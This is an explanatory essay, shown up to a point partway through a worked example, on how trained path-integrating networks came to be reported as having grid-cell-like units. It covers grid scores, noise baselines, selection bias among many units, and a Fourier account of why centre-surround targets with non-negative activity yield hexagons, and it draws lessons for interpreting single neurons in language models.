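# What the grid-cell controversy in trained networks teaches about interpreting single units

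## Grid cells, path integration and the scoring of single units

An artificial neural network consists of many small computing elements called units. At every step, each unit combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. Researchers who want to understand a trained network often start with one unit, recording its activation over many inputs and looking for a pattern. A very clear pattern may be evidence that the unit stands for something, and the network may depend on the unit for its task. But the pattern may also result from a choice the programmer made when setting up the training, or the search method may find similar patterns in almost any network.

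A dispute in neuroscience makes this question unusually concrete. From 2018 on, several groups trained networks to keep track of their own position and reported units that were active in a regular triangular pattern across space, much like grid cells, a type of neuron in the mammalian brain. Other groups trained many more such networks and disagreed about what the resemblance meant. Both sides could compare their units with the same biology, since the real cells had been well measured long before the networks existed. They also had a standard score for the pattern.

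### Place cells and grid cells

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in learning and memory, that fires when the animal is in one or a few spots. Grid cells are one stage earlier, in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded 211 cells there in 14 rats that ran around in enclosures up to 2 m across. Each grid cell fired at many spots, which lay at the corners of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor. Some authors call this lattice triangular and others call it hexagonal, because each point has six nearest neighbours at 60-degree intervals. Earlier recordings in smaller boxes had shown several firing spots per cell but no regularity, because the pattern is visible only when the recordings cover a large enough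 area.

The distance between neighbouring firing spots ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but within one cell's grid it varied with a standard deviation of only 3.2 cm. The grid persisted through half an hour of total darkness with its spacing unchanged, though in most cells the spots shifted or blurred a little. This was an early reason to think that grid cells use information about the animal's own movements as well as what it sees.

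Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list four properties that a model of grid cells should reproduce. The best known is the hexagonal pattern of a single cell. Another is that grid cells come in modules, whose members share one spacing and one orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so that together they cover every position. Hafting and colleagues had already seen this among cells on the same electrode bundle, where spacing varied by about 2 cm and orientation by less than 2 degrees, while the shifts looked random.

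An animal also has several modules, each with its own lattice. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* (Tukker, Beed and colleagues, 2021) puts the number at four or more. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* reports that the ratio between the spacings of successive modules ranges from 1.2 to 2.0, with averages between 1.4 and 1.7. Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire on a lattice of positions but only while the animal faces a particular direction.

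The benefit of having several modules is easiest to see on a straight track. A single grid cell cannot give a position, because it fires in many places. A whole module with a spacing of 40 cm narrows the position down a little, but it is in the same state at 20, 60, 100 and 140 cm. With a second module spaced at 56 cm, a ratio of 1.4, the joint state repeats only after 280 cm. So a model that produces hexagonal units in a single module has reproduced the most visually striking property of grid cells but not the one that makes the code useful over long distances.

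### Path integration

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Suppose an animal starts at the origin, runs east for one second at 50 cm/s, north for two seconds at 20 cm/s, and then west for one second at 20 cm/s. Its displacements are 50 cm east, 40 cm north and 20 cm west, which puts it 30 cm east and 40 cm north of the start. Home is therefore 50 cm away in a straight line, and the animal can work this out without a landmark. In symbols, the rule at each step is

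position(t + 1) = position(t) + velocity(t) × Δt.

Errors add up in the same way as movements, so a bias of 1 cm per step in a constant direction grows to a metre after a hundred steps.

A brain or network that holds position as a pattern of activity, g(x), needs a way to turn g(x) into g(x + Δx) after a movement Δx. Dorrell and Whittington explain why cells that are shifted copies of one another suit this job. With place cells, the active cell and the movement together determine which cell should be active next, but the system needs a cell for every position. Cells with several irregular firing spots can encode more positions, but the update is complicated because one cell's activity no longer determines what should follow a step north. Within a grid module the update is simple again, because a step north from any of a cell's firing spots always leads to a firing spot of the same other cell.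 This advantage depends on how the cells in the module relate to one another, so a single cell does not have it on its own.

To train a network on path integration, researchers usually choose a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other from step to step. In its simplest version the calculation is

h(t) = f(W h(t − 1) + M v(t)), and output(t) = R h(t).

Here h(t) lists the activations of all the hidden units, v(t) is the velocity, W, M and R are tables of adjustable weights, and f is a fixed function applied to each unit, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, adopted a training procedure from earlier papers. A program simulates paths through a square arena 2.2 m on a side. The network receives the starting position and then only the velocities. A training algorithm adjusts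 the weights to reduce the mismatch between the network's output at each step and an encoding of the true position. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful if the position decoded from its output was off by less than 10 cm.

The programmer chooses the network's readout target, which is the encoding it has to output. The target can be a pair of coordinates or a population of simulated place cells, each with a bump of activity around its own location, as in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023). In either case, the training error depends on the outputs and, in some versions, on a penalty for large weights, but it has no explicit term for hexagons. Hexagons that appear among the hidden units therefore look like a discovery, and much of the later argument is over whether the choice of readout target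 had already built them in.

### From activity to a grid score

The evidence that a unit is grid-like is nearly always a rate map together with a grid score. To make the map, the researcher runs the trained network along paths long enough to cover the arena, divides the floor into square bins, and averages the unit's activation over all visits to each bin. With 20 bins along each wall, a 2.2 m arena gives 400 numbers. This averaging loses information. For example, a conjunctive unit that is active on a lattice, but only when the simulated animal heads west, can yield much the same map as a unit whose activation doesn't depend on heading.

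The next step is to correlate the map λ(x, y) with shifted copies of itself. The autocorrelogram plots, for every possible horizontal and vertical shift, the Pearson correlation between the map and the copy where they overlap. It has a peak of 1 at its centre, where the shift is zero. If the map is a triangular lattice, six more peaks surround the centre, one for each direction in which a shift by one lattice spacing brings the map back onto itself. Very large shifts leave too little overlap, so *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* excludes any with fewer than 20 overlapping bins.

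The score then measures how well those six peaks repeat under rotation. *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* describes the cutting in detail: cover the central peak with a disc whose radius is half the distance to the closest other peak, and discard everything beyond one and a half times the distance to the outermost of the six. What remains is a ring. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and each time compute its correlation C with the unrotated ring. The usual grid score is

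G = min(C60, C120) − max(C30, C90, C150).

A hexagonal pattern matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150, so G is high. Since correlations lie between −1 and 1, G can range from −2 to 2. An autocorrelogram also looks the same after half a turn, so C120 should equal C60 and C150 should equal C30, apart from small errors due to the square bins. The formula therefore reduces to C60 minus the larger of C30 and C90. The table shows the results for idealised rings whose values follow a single cosine with six, four or two cycles per turn.

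| Pattern in the rate map | C30, C150 | C60, C120 | C90 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular lattice | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Square lattice | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Parallel stripes | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Papers calculate the score in slightly different ways, which changes the results. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* replaces the minimum and maximum with averages, which gives the square lattice and the stripes in the table the same score of −0.5. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) computes each unit's score for a range of ring sizes and keeps the highest. This is sensible when the spacing is unknown, but it makes an irregular map more likely to score well by chance.

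Researchers have not agreed on a cutoff above which an artificial unit counts as grid-like. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) uses 0.37. Schaeffer and colleagues use 0.8 in one of their comparisons, and count a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit passes. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports 58 grid-like units in one network at a cutoff of 0.3, and lowers the cutoff to 0.1 when it compares training conditions. Even at a fixed cutoff, the count can vary widely between training runs. Ten networks in the 2026 paper that differed only in their seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices) had an average of 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The count of place-like units hardly varied, averaging 299.4 with a standard deviation of 4.9.

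Researchers commonly set the cutoff for recorded neurons from the data. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* shifts a neuron's whole spike sequence in time by at least 20 seconds relative to the animal's path, which breaks the link between firing and place. It then uses the scores of this shuffled data as the chance level. For artificial units, Sorscher and colleagues compared scores with those of smoothed random maps.

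The grid score can mislead even with a well-chosen cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a unit can score high because its map has triangular symmetry, without any periodic pattern, and they treat the number of units above the cutoff as an upper bound on the number of grid cells. For example, a unit might be active at only three spots, the corners of an equilateral triangle with 40 cm sides. Shifting the map 40 cm along any side, in either direction, lays one spot on top of another. These six shifts are 60 degrees apart, so the autocorrelogram has six peaks in a regular hexagon, in the same places as for a true lattice with 40 cm spacing, and the ring contains little else. Yet the true lattice would have about 35 spots in a 2.2 m arena. This difference is obvious in the rate maps, which is a good reason to look at them as well as the scores.

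The score also describes only one unit at a time. It can't show whether other units share the same lattice with different shifts, or whether there is more than one module, so three of the four biological properties need separate tests. Because the calculation uses only the unit's activity, a unit whose output connections are all zero would get the same score as one with identical activity that the whole network depends on.

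### A circuit built by hand

In a continuous attractor network, the link between a grid map and path integration is known because the modeller wired it in. A pattern of activity in such a network is stable at any of a continuous range of positions, so it can stay where it is or be shifted by a weak input. In the textbook wiring, each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those in a ring further out. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated networks whose neurons only inhibit each other and found that this is enough, provided that the whole network also receives a broad excitatory input. Activity that starts out nearly uniform breaks up into blobs, which settle into a triangular lattice across the sheet of neurons.

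To turn that lattice on the sheet into a lattice in the room, Burak and Fiete gave each neuron a preferred direction of movement and shifted its outgoing connections by two neurons in that direction. While the rat stands still, neurons with opposite preferences push the pattern equally, so it stays in place. When the rat runs north, the north-preferring neurons receive more input and the whole pattern slides one way across the sheet, in proportion to the distance run. A given neuron becomes active each time a blob passes over it, and since the blobs are evenly spaced, its rate map is a grid. Burak and Fiete simulated a sheet of 128 × 128 neurons with opposite edges joined, using the recorded path of a real rat as input. After about 260 m and 20 minutes, the network's position estimate was off by less than 15 cm, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 cm.

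In this model, a sharp rate map is evidence that the network integrates accurately. Burak and Fiete note that if the internal position estimate drifted by half a grid spacing, a neuron would start to fire between its old firing spots, and over a long run its map would blur until no grid was left. But this inference relies on the model's wiring, in which the neurons with grid maps are the ones that carry the position estimate. In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand whether this is true. Other units could do the integration, and a grid-like unit could simply receive the result.

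Sorscher and colleagues raise a different objection to hand-built models. The designer tunes the connections to produce hexagons, so the model cannot show that hexagons are the best solution to any problem. This objection is fair, and it was a large part of the case for training networks instead. But nobody plans the wiring of a trained network, so its units need interpreting.

### Neurons in a language model

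A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each token, which successive layers revise. Most layers contain a block of units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the token's current list x by its own input weights w, adds a constant b and applies a fixed function f, giving the activation a = f(w · x + b). It then multiplies a fixed list of output weights by a and adds the result to the token's list. A neuron therefore has one activation value for each token, as a unit in a path-integrating network does for each time step.

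A neuron in a language model has no equivalent of the arena. A researcher can sample every part of a square floor and plot a unit's activity across it in one picture, but nobody can sample all possible text. The nearest thing to a rate map is a collection of passages with the neuron's activation marked on each token, and people usually read only the passages where the activation is strongest. They also have no shape fixed in advance, like the hexagon, against which to score what they find.

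Many of these neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things, such as a programming construct and a group of surnames. Researchers therefore often study features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a weighted combination of many units, that they take to represent one thing. The most direct test of the role of a neuron, feature or grid-like unit is ablation, which means removing or silencing it, for example by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring what the network can no longer do. Some of the papers on path integration call this pruning. A large loss of performance shows that the network was using the unit, although fixing an activation at a value it rarely takes can itself do damage. A small loss is harder to interpret, because other units may carry the same information.

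## The first trained networks reported to contain grid-like units

Two papers from 2018 started the dispute. In both, researchers trained a recurrent network to path-integrate, drew rate maps for its units and found regular patterns in some of them. The networks differed in architecture and readout targets, and each team got the patterns only after adding particular constraints to training. A slightly older network had learned to navigate very well, apparently without grids.

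### Networks that output coordinates

Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, set a simulated rat a harder problem than pure path integration. In one version the rat did not know where in the enclosure it started, and in another it did not know the enclosure's shape. It had noisy estimates of its own speed and direction, plus a noisy reading of distance and angle whenever it touched a wall. The walls were featureless, so a single touch fitted many positions. The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose units have gates that control what they store and forget. It had 256 units and output the rat's position as x and y coordinates.

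Kanitscheider and Fiete compared their network with a particle filter, a statistical method that keeps many estimates of position at once and reweights them as evidence comes in. In a familiar enclosure, the network's error fell as fast and as far as that of a filter with 1,000 estimates that was given the exact layout of the walls. When the enclosure could be any of 100, the network did about as well as a filter with 10,000 estimates. Its hidden units resembled place cells. They were active in areas that stayed the same within an enclosure but differed between enclosures, and their activity depended little on heading.

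Kanitscheider and Fiete reported no grid-like units, but they printed maps from only a handful of units that they considered typical, so this doesn't establish that there were none. Their network for 100 enclosures had extra outputs that identified the current enclosure, and the hidden units most strongly connected to those outputs tended to be the least selective for place. A neat spatial map was therefore a poor guide to which units mattered for identifying the enclosure.

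Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, also had their network output x and y, but it was smaller and simpler. Each of its 100 units has an internal state s, which changes over time according to

τ ds_i/dt = −s_i + Σ_j W_ij u_j + Σ_k M_ik I_k + b_i + ξ_i, with u_i = tanh(s_i).

The inputs I are the speed and direction of movement, b_i is a learned constant, and ξ_i is random noise. The function tanh maps the state to an activation u_i between −1 and 1, which can be negative, unlike a neuron's firing rate. Without input from the others, a unit's state decays to a fixed value, so the units must keep one another active for the network to store its position.

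Training minimised the sum of the squared error of the two coordinates, a penalty on large input and output weights, and the average squared activation. Cueva and Wei call the last term a metabolic cost because it stands for the energy a brain spends on firing. They also set the speed input to zero for much of the time, for example 90%, so that the network had to keep its position estimate steady against the noise while the animal stood still.

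Cueva and Wei then sorted the units by their rate maps. Some were grid-like, with several round spots of activity arranged on a lattice. Others were active along one wall, like the border cells of the entorhinal cortex, and some were band cells, with stripes that usually ran parallel to a wall. Most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. Many units also responded roughly linearly to running speed. Researchers have recorded neurons of all these types in the entorhinal cortex, and Cueva and Wei took the variety as evidence for the model. They also took the order of appearance as evidence, because border units came first in training and grid-like units later, much as border cells appear in rats at about two weeks of age and mature grid cells at about four.

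The lattices matched the biology less well because their shape depended on the arena. Hexagonal and triangular arenas gave nearly triangular lattices, while a square arena tended to give rectangular ones. Rats have triangular lattices even in square boxes. A unit with an ideal square lattice would fail any of the grid-score cutoffs in use. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats have usually been in enclosures of several shapes, and proposed raising rats in a single square enclosure to see whether their grids would be square. The experiment is reasonable, but without its result the mismatch remains. They also acknowledged that their patterns repeated only a few times across the arena and did not come in several spacings, so the network had nothing like the brain's multiple modules.

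Grids appeared only when the training included both the noise and the metabolic cost, so the finding is about path integration under those constraints. Cueva and Wei say this, although they also describe the match with the entorhinal cortex as strong evidence that its neurons form an efficient code for position. The network also used the walls to correct its errors. Whenever a simulated step would have left the arena, the program drew a new direction, so unusual turns indicated that a wall was near. The network's squared error grew steadily without such encounters and dropped after each one, which kept it stable over runs at least 10,000 times longer than the 500 steps of training. In Burak and Fiete's hand-built circuit, a grid map that stays sharp over a long run implies accurate integration, but this network's long-run accuracy depended partly on the walls.

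Cueva and Wei also looked at the trained connections, which did not seem to resemble the wiring of standard attractor models. They left open how the network produced its lattices.

### A larger network with place-cell targets

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, reported hexagonal patterns like those found in rats. The simulated arena was a square 2.2 m on a side. An LSTM with 128 units received the simulated animal's speed and turning rate. It passed its activations to a linear layer of 512 units, each of which computed a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant. The linear layer fed the outputs, which had to match 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. Head-direction cells are neurons that fire when the animal faces a particular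 way.

The target for place cell i, with its centre at a randomly chosen point μ_i, was

c_i(x) = exp(−|x − μ_i|² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−|x − μ_j|² / 2σ²).

The supplement by Banino and colleagues gives the width σ as 1 cm, which is very narrow for an arena where the 256 centres are on average about 14 cm apart. If the nearest centre is 5 cm away and the next nearest 7 cm, the exponents are −12.5 and −24.5, so the nearest cell's target is e¹², or about 160,000, times as large as the next nearest cell's. Almost everywhere in the arena, the target in effect identifies the closest of the 256 centres. Real place cells have much broader, overlapping areas of activity. Banino and colleagues defended the general choice of place and head-direction targets on the grounds that both cell types lie close to grid cells and appear in rat pups before mature grid cells do.

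During training, dropout silenced a random half of the linear layer's units at every step, so the network couldn't rely on any single unit. After training, its position error at the end of a 15-second path averaged 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the 512 linear units (25.2%) as grid-like. A further 10.2% resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% border cells. The spacing of the grid-like units ranged from 28 to 115 cm and fell into three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. Spacing increases by a factor of about 1.5 from one cluster to the next, which is within the range for real modules. This was the most impressive part of the match, because the targets specified no such ratio. However, the clusters are based on spacing alone, while the cells in a real module also share an orientation.

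Banino and colleagues counted a unit as grid-like if its grid score was above 0.37. According to the supplement, they derived this threshold by shuffling each unit's rate map 100 times. For each shuffle, they divided the map into its separate blobs of activity, moved the peak of each blob to a random place and rebuilt the blob around it as far as possible. They scored the shuffled maps in the same way as the original and took the 95th percentile of those scores as the unit's threshold. The 0.37 figure is the average of these thresholds over units. As a check, they also scored the units of 500 untrained networks, but this gave a lower threshold, so they kept 0.37.

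By construction, about 5% of shuffled maps pass, which would be about 26 units in a layer of 512. The 129 units that passed are roughly five times that number. Banino and colleagues also trained the network 100 times from different random starting points, and on average 23% of the units passed, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

The researchers concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", in contrast with earlier hand-built models. The contrast is fair, but "generic" is harder to accept because the network had very particular targets and grids did not appear without dropout. The researchers reported the dependence on dropout themselves, called regularisation critical to the result, and mentioned Kanitscheider and Fiete's network in the same passage.

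The grid-like units are in the linear layer, which receives input from the LSTM but sends nothing back to it, so they cannot carry the position estimate from one step to the next. The 128 LSTM units do all of the path integration, and the grid-like units receive the result.

The finished network's behaviour doesn't require grid-like maps, or any other particular maps, in the linear layer. If m is the LSTM's activations, the linear layer computes g = A m + b and sends W g to the outputs. For any invertible matrix Z, replacing A and b with ZA and Zb, and W with WZ⁻¹, leaves every output unchanged but makes each linear unit a mixture of the old ones, with a different rate map. Sorscher and colleagues use the same freedom in their theory. Training can favour some mixtures over others only through something that treats the units individually, as dropout does.

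### Comparing the units with smoothed noise

Sorscher and colleagues compared the maps published by Banino's team with random maps and found that the units scored no higher than the random maps did. This result is compatible with that of the shuffling test because the two baselines are built differently.

Any map can be written as a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel stripes with its own direction and wavelength. To make a filtered-noise map, Sorscher and colleagues draw random strengths only for waves with at most 0.0625 cycles per pixel, which means a wavelength of at least 16 pixels. They add up these waves and cut out a square of 40 × 40 pixels, which fits at most two and a half cycles of any wave along a side. The resulting map is smooth, and the procedure involves no animal, task or preference for hexagons. Scoring many such maps gives the distribution of grid scores that smoothness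 alone produces.

Some of these noise maps score well because a map with only a few hills can look regular by coincidence. The hills in a smooth map also tend to be spaced apart, while the shuffling procedure places each blob at random, which is probably why shuffled maps score lower. If the scores of the 512 units have the same distribution as those of the noise maps, about a quarter of the noise maps would also pass 0.37. The 129 units that pass would then be five times the number expected from the shuffled maps, but the same as the number expected from the noise maps.

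The noise maps are the fairer comparison for a claim about hexagons. A unit in a network that tracks position will almost inevitably have activity that changes gradually from place to place, so the baseline should have this property too. The comparison depends on the cutoff, because changing the longest or shortest wavelength changes the size of the hills, and a fair test needs noise about as coarse as the units' own maps. Sorscher and colleagues also had a rival model to promote, but their check needs only the published maps and a short program, so anyone who suspects the cutoff can try another.

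The 100 repeated trainings rule out a single lucky run, but they don't show that the grids are genuine, because in each run about a quarter of random maps would pass too. If each of the 512 units were an independent random map with a 23% chance of passing, the share that passes would vary between networks with a standard deviation of √(0.23 × 0.77 / 512), or 1.9 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 2.8 points, so the trained networks were no more consistent than random maps would be.

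In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had already remarked on how heterogeneous the patterns were in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. When they trained networks on the same sharply peaked targets, they got amorphous patterns that only occasionally looked hexagonal. The later paper also reports that when the simulated animal walked out where a wall had been removed, most of the hidden activity in Banino's network froze at its boundary values, whereas real grid cells keep firing in a spatial pattern.

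Sorscher and colleagues also tested how well different sets of maps could be combined to predict the rate maps of recorded entorhinal neurons. The units from Banino's network did about as well as those from their own, and nearly as well as neurons from another animal. Surprisingly, so did random maps whose average and spatial correlations had been matched to the recordings. At least by this measure, a good fit to brain data is weak evidence that a network has the brain's grids.

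The 512 units have stable maps, and the network computes its position outputs from them, so they are not just noise. But given the baseline, the share of units above the threshold can't be used to infer a special tendency towards hexagons. Banino and colleagues also silenced grid-like units in a navigating agent, and that evidence has to be judged separately.

### Picking the best units out of many

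Noise is a bigger problem when there are more units to choose from. Suppose only one chance map in 1,000 passes a threshold. The expected number of passes among n units is then n/1,000, and if the units are independent, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Units examined | Expected passes | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 512 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 98% |
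| 36,864 | 36.9 | practically 100% |

The first three rows give the sizes of Cueva and Wei's network, Banino's linear layer, and the main network of Sorscher and colleagues. The last row gives the number of neurons in the blocks between the attention layers of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 (12 layers with 3,072 neurons each). A pattern that would be remarkable in one neuron picked in advance will turn up about 37 times in this model by chance.

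Units in the same network are rarely independent. All 512 maps in Banino's linear layer, for instance, are mixtures of the same 128 LSTM maps. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of passes, but it clusters them, so one network may have none and the next a dozen. If every unit were a copy of the same one, the probability of at least one pass would be one in 1,000. Looking for several patterns, however, raises the expected number. A researcher who checks 4,096 units for grids, borders, bands and place fields, each with its own one-in-1,000 threshold, should expect about 16 passes.

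Sorscher and colleagues use a common type of figure, showing the 25 most grid-like cells or units from each of two sets of brain recordings, their own network, and Banino's network. The recorded cells and the units from their own network have strikingly regular hexagons, and Banino's do not. The figure is good evidence against Banino's network, because if even the 25 best-scoring units are irregular, the other 487 are unlikely to support the claim that the network contains grid-like units.

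A figure of a network's 25 highest-scoring units can show that very regular units exist and how regular they get, but not how common they are. Twenty-five units are the top 5% of 512 but the top 0.6% of 4,096, so the larger network would look better in such a figure even if both had the same distribution of scores. The figure also can't show whether noise would have produced 25 equally good units. Sorscher and colleagues address this by plotting the scores of all the hidden units in their network next to those of the noise maps. When activations cannot go below zero, the network's scores are higher.

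A simple safeguard would be to generate as many noise maps as the network has units and print the best 25 beside the network's best maps. Publishing every unit's map is better still. In 2018, Cueva and Wei did this for all 100 units in their network, and Banino and colleagues did it for all 512 in theirs. The noise comparison was possible only because both teams published these maps.

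## Why centre-surround targets lead to hexagonal patterns

The networks in which Sorscher and colleagues found regular hexagons differed from Banino's in two main ways. Their readout target had a suppressed ring around each place cell's centre, and their hidden units' activations could not go below zero. Sorscher and colleagues published a mathematical explanation of the hexagons in 2019 and extended it in 2023. Part of this explanation comes from the model in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016), which had no velocity input and did no path integration.

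### Three architectures with the same patterns

In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network on simulated place-cell activity in the usual 2.2 m arena. One was the single-layer network from 2016, which receives place-cell activity as input and compresses it into a few units. The other two were a simple recurrent network and an LSTM with a linear layer and dropout, as in Banino's design. Both received only velocities and had to path-integrate.

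When the place cells had Gaussian bumps with a width σ of 20 cm, all three networks developed square lattices. With a centre-surround target, all three developed irregular patterns of spaced-out spots that formed no lattice. When the researchers kept the centre-surround target and also ruled out negative activations, all three developed regular hexagonal patterns. In the recurrent network, this only required replacing tanh with a function that sets negative values to zero. Penalising negative activations instead of ruling them out also worked, according to the 2023 paper.

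Since such different networks change in the same way, the cause is probably something they share. But the comparison is not perfectly controlled. For the LSTM, Sorscher and colleagues (2023) list 5 cm bumps, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,500 batches of training data among the settings for square lattices. For the centre-surround target, they list a learning rate of 0.0001, 10,000 batches and different layer sizes. The simple recurrent network's change from irregular patterns to hexagons is a better controlled comparison.

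The clearest numbers on non-negativity come from the 2016 model, which had 625 place cells as inputs and a single output unit. Each connection grew when its input and the output were active together, with a correction that kept the weights from growing without limit. This rule makes the weights converge to the first principal component, the weighted combination of inputs that captures the most variance. Over about 1,500 simulations, the average grid score was 1.07 when the weights could not be negative and 0.30 when they could. A similar score for square symmetry rose from 0.07 with this constraint to 0.73 without it. Networks that started with stripes or squares in their weights still ended up with hexagons.

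*Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* reports that non-negative weights produced hexagons only when the inputs averaged zero over space or time, and that plain Gaussian inputs produced none. A centre-surround shape is one way to give the inputs a zero average.

Sorscher and colleagues also added a penalty on large recurrent weights (weight decay) to help the network track position outside the training arena. A stronger penalty reduced the error there, up to the point where training failed. The penalty did not account for the hexagons, because at every penalty strength the average grid score was much higher in networks with non-negative activations than in those with tanh. Both kinds of network could path-integrate accurately inside the arena, so the task did not require hexagons either.

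### From the target to a ring of waves

All three networks have to produce place-cell activity as a weighted sum of the activations of their hidden or linear units. The theory covers only this part of the problem. Let P be a table of target activity, with a row for each position on the floor and a column for each place cell. Let G be the corresponding table for the units and W the readout weights. The error is then

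E = ‖P − GW‖².

For a single unit, G is just a rate map g. Suppose that the squares of its values add up to one, which limits its total activity. With the best possible readout weights, the error becomes

E = ‖P‖² − gᵀSg, where S = PPᵀ.

The best map is therefore the one that maximizes gᵀSg, where S(x, x′) measures how similar the target activity is at positions x and x′. With a centre-surround target, this similarity is high for positions close together, negative for positions somewhat further apart, and near zero beyond that.

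If place cells of the same shape cover the floor evenly, S(x, x′) depends only on the displacement from x to x′. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are striped waves like those that make up the filtered-noise maps: multiplying S by one of them gives the same stripes again, scaled by a number called the eigenvalue. This is exact if the arena's opposite edges join up and approximate if it has walls. The eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k is

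|p̂(k)|²,

where p̂ is the Fourier transform of one place cell's target. The frequency k is in radians per metre, so the wavelength is 2π/k. The wave with the largest eigenvalue, or most power, does the most to reproduce the target.

According to Sorscher and colleagues, each wave in g grows during training at a rate given by its eigenvalue, so the waves with the largest eigenvalues outgrow the rest. Their equation has nearly the same form as the one for activity in a continuous attractor network, with S in place of the hand-chosen connections. In an attractor network the waves form across a sheet of neurons, whereas these form across the floor, in one unit's rate map, over the course of training.

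A plain Gaussian bump has the most power at zero frequency, which corresponds to a uniform map. The longest waves that fit in the arena have the next most. These run parallel to the walls, and adding the two directions gives a square pattern. With σ = 20 cm in a 2.2 m arena, a wave 2.2 m long has 72% of the power of the uniform map, but a wave 1.1 m long has only 27%, so the longest waves have a clear advantage. With the 1 cm bumps that Banino's team used, even a wave 22 cm long has 92%. Hardly any wave then has an advantage over the others, which fits the amorphous patterns that Sorscher and colleagues got with those targets.

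The derivation does not quite cover the square lattices that Cueva and Wei found. Their network outputs coordinates, and the similarity between two pairs of coordinates depends on the positions themselves, not just on the displacement between them. Sorscher and colleagues reproduced the square lattices using place-cell outputs, so the explanation applies to Cueva and Wei's network only by analogy.

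A very long wave hardly varies between the centre and surround of the target, so their contributions cancel. A very short wave averages out within the centre. The target's power is therefore greatest at intermediate wavelengths, and because the target is round, its power is the same in every direction. The strongest waves therefore lie on a ring in a two-dimensional frequency plot. Any mixture of these waves reproduces the target equally well, so unconstrained networks develop irregular patterns.

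### Why non-negative maps favour three waves

A wave goes below zero as often as above it, so a non-negative map made of waves needs a constant baseline. The baseline doesn't help reproduce a target whose average is zero. Since total activity is limited, the best map is the one that uses the least of it on the baseline.

A single wave with a height of 1 goes down to −1 and needs a baseline of 1. Two such waves at right angles go down to −2 where their troughs cross, so they need a baseline of 2. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, lined up so that their peaks coincide, reach a height of 3 but need a baseline of only 1.5, because their three troughs never meet at one point. The table shows what share of the map's squared activity is in the useful waves once the baseline is added. The last column allows for weaker extra waves that reduce the baseline, and its figures are converted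 from *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*.

| Waves on the ring | Baseline | Useful share | Useful share with extra waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (stripes) | 1 | 33% | at most 50% |
| Two at 90 degrees (squares) | 2 | 20% | at most 50% |
| Three at 60 degrees (hexagons) | 1.5 | 40% | at least 51% |

The 51% comes from one hexagonal map, which is not necessarily the best, so the true advantage of hexagons may be larger. The calculation also assumes a very large arena and a very thin ring.

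Sorscher and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different route. They add a weak penalty on negative activity and approximate it by a sum of powers of g. The constant, linear and squared terms do not affect which pattern is best, but the cubed term does. The cube of a single wave averages to zero over the floor, and so does the cube of the sum of two waves at right angles. The average is nonzero only if the map contains three waves whose frequencies, drawn as arrows, add up to zero. On a thin ring all the arrows have the same length, so three can add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. The stripes of these three waves are at 60 degrees to one another and produce a hexagonal lattice.

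Even a very weak penalty is enough in this argument, because the mixtures on the ring are otherwise tied. The penalty does not have to forbid negative activity. Many other constraints that treat positive and negative values differently would also work, whereas tanh treats them symmetrically.

The argument favours hexagons less strongly in a large population because, as the number of units grows, they use waves from a thicker ring, where other sets of three arrows also add up to zero. A significant fraction of the maps in the simulations by Sorscher and colleagues were still hexagonal.

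### A worked example in two dimensions

A centre-surround target has a narrow bump and a wider one, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Schaeffer and colleagues define the surround scale as σ₂/σ₁, and their best settings for producing grids were σ₁ = 0.12 m and a scale of 2, which gives σ₂ = 0.24 m. Sorscher and colleagues give the two widths as 20 and 40 cm in 2023, and the Fourier analysis in the 2016 paper also uses a surround twice as wide as the centre. In all three papers, the factor of 2 applies to the width, not its square.

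If the bumps have heights a₁ and a₂, the target's Fourier transform in two dimensions is, up to a constant factor,

p̂(k) = a₁σ₁² exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − a₂σ₂² exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

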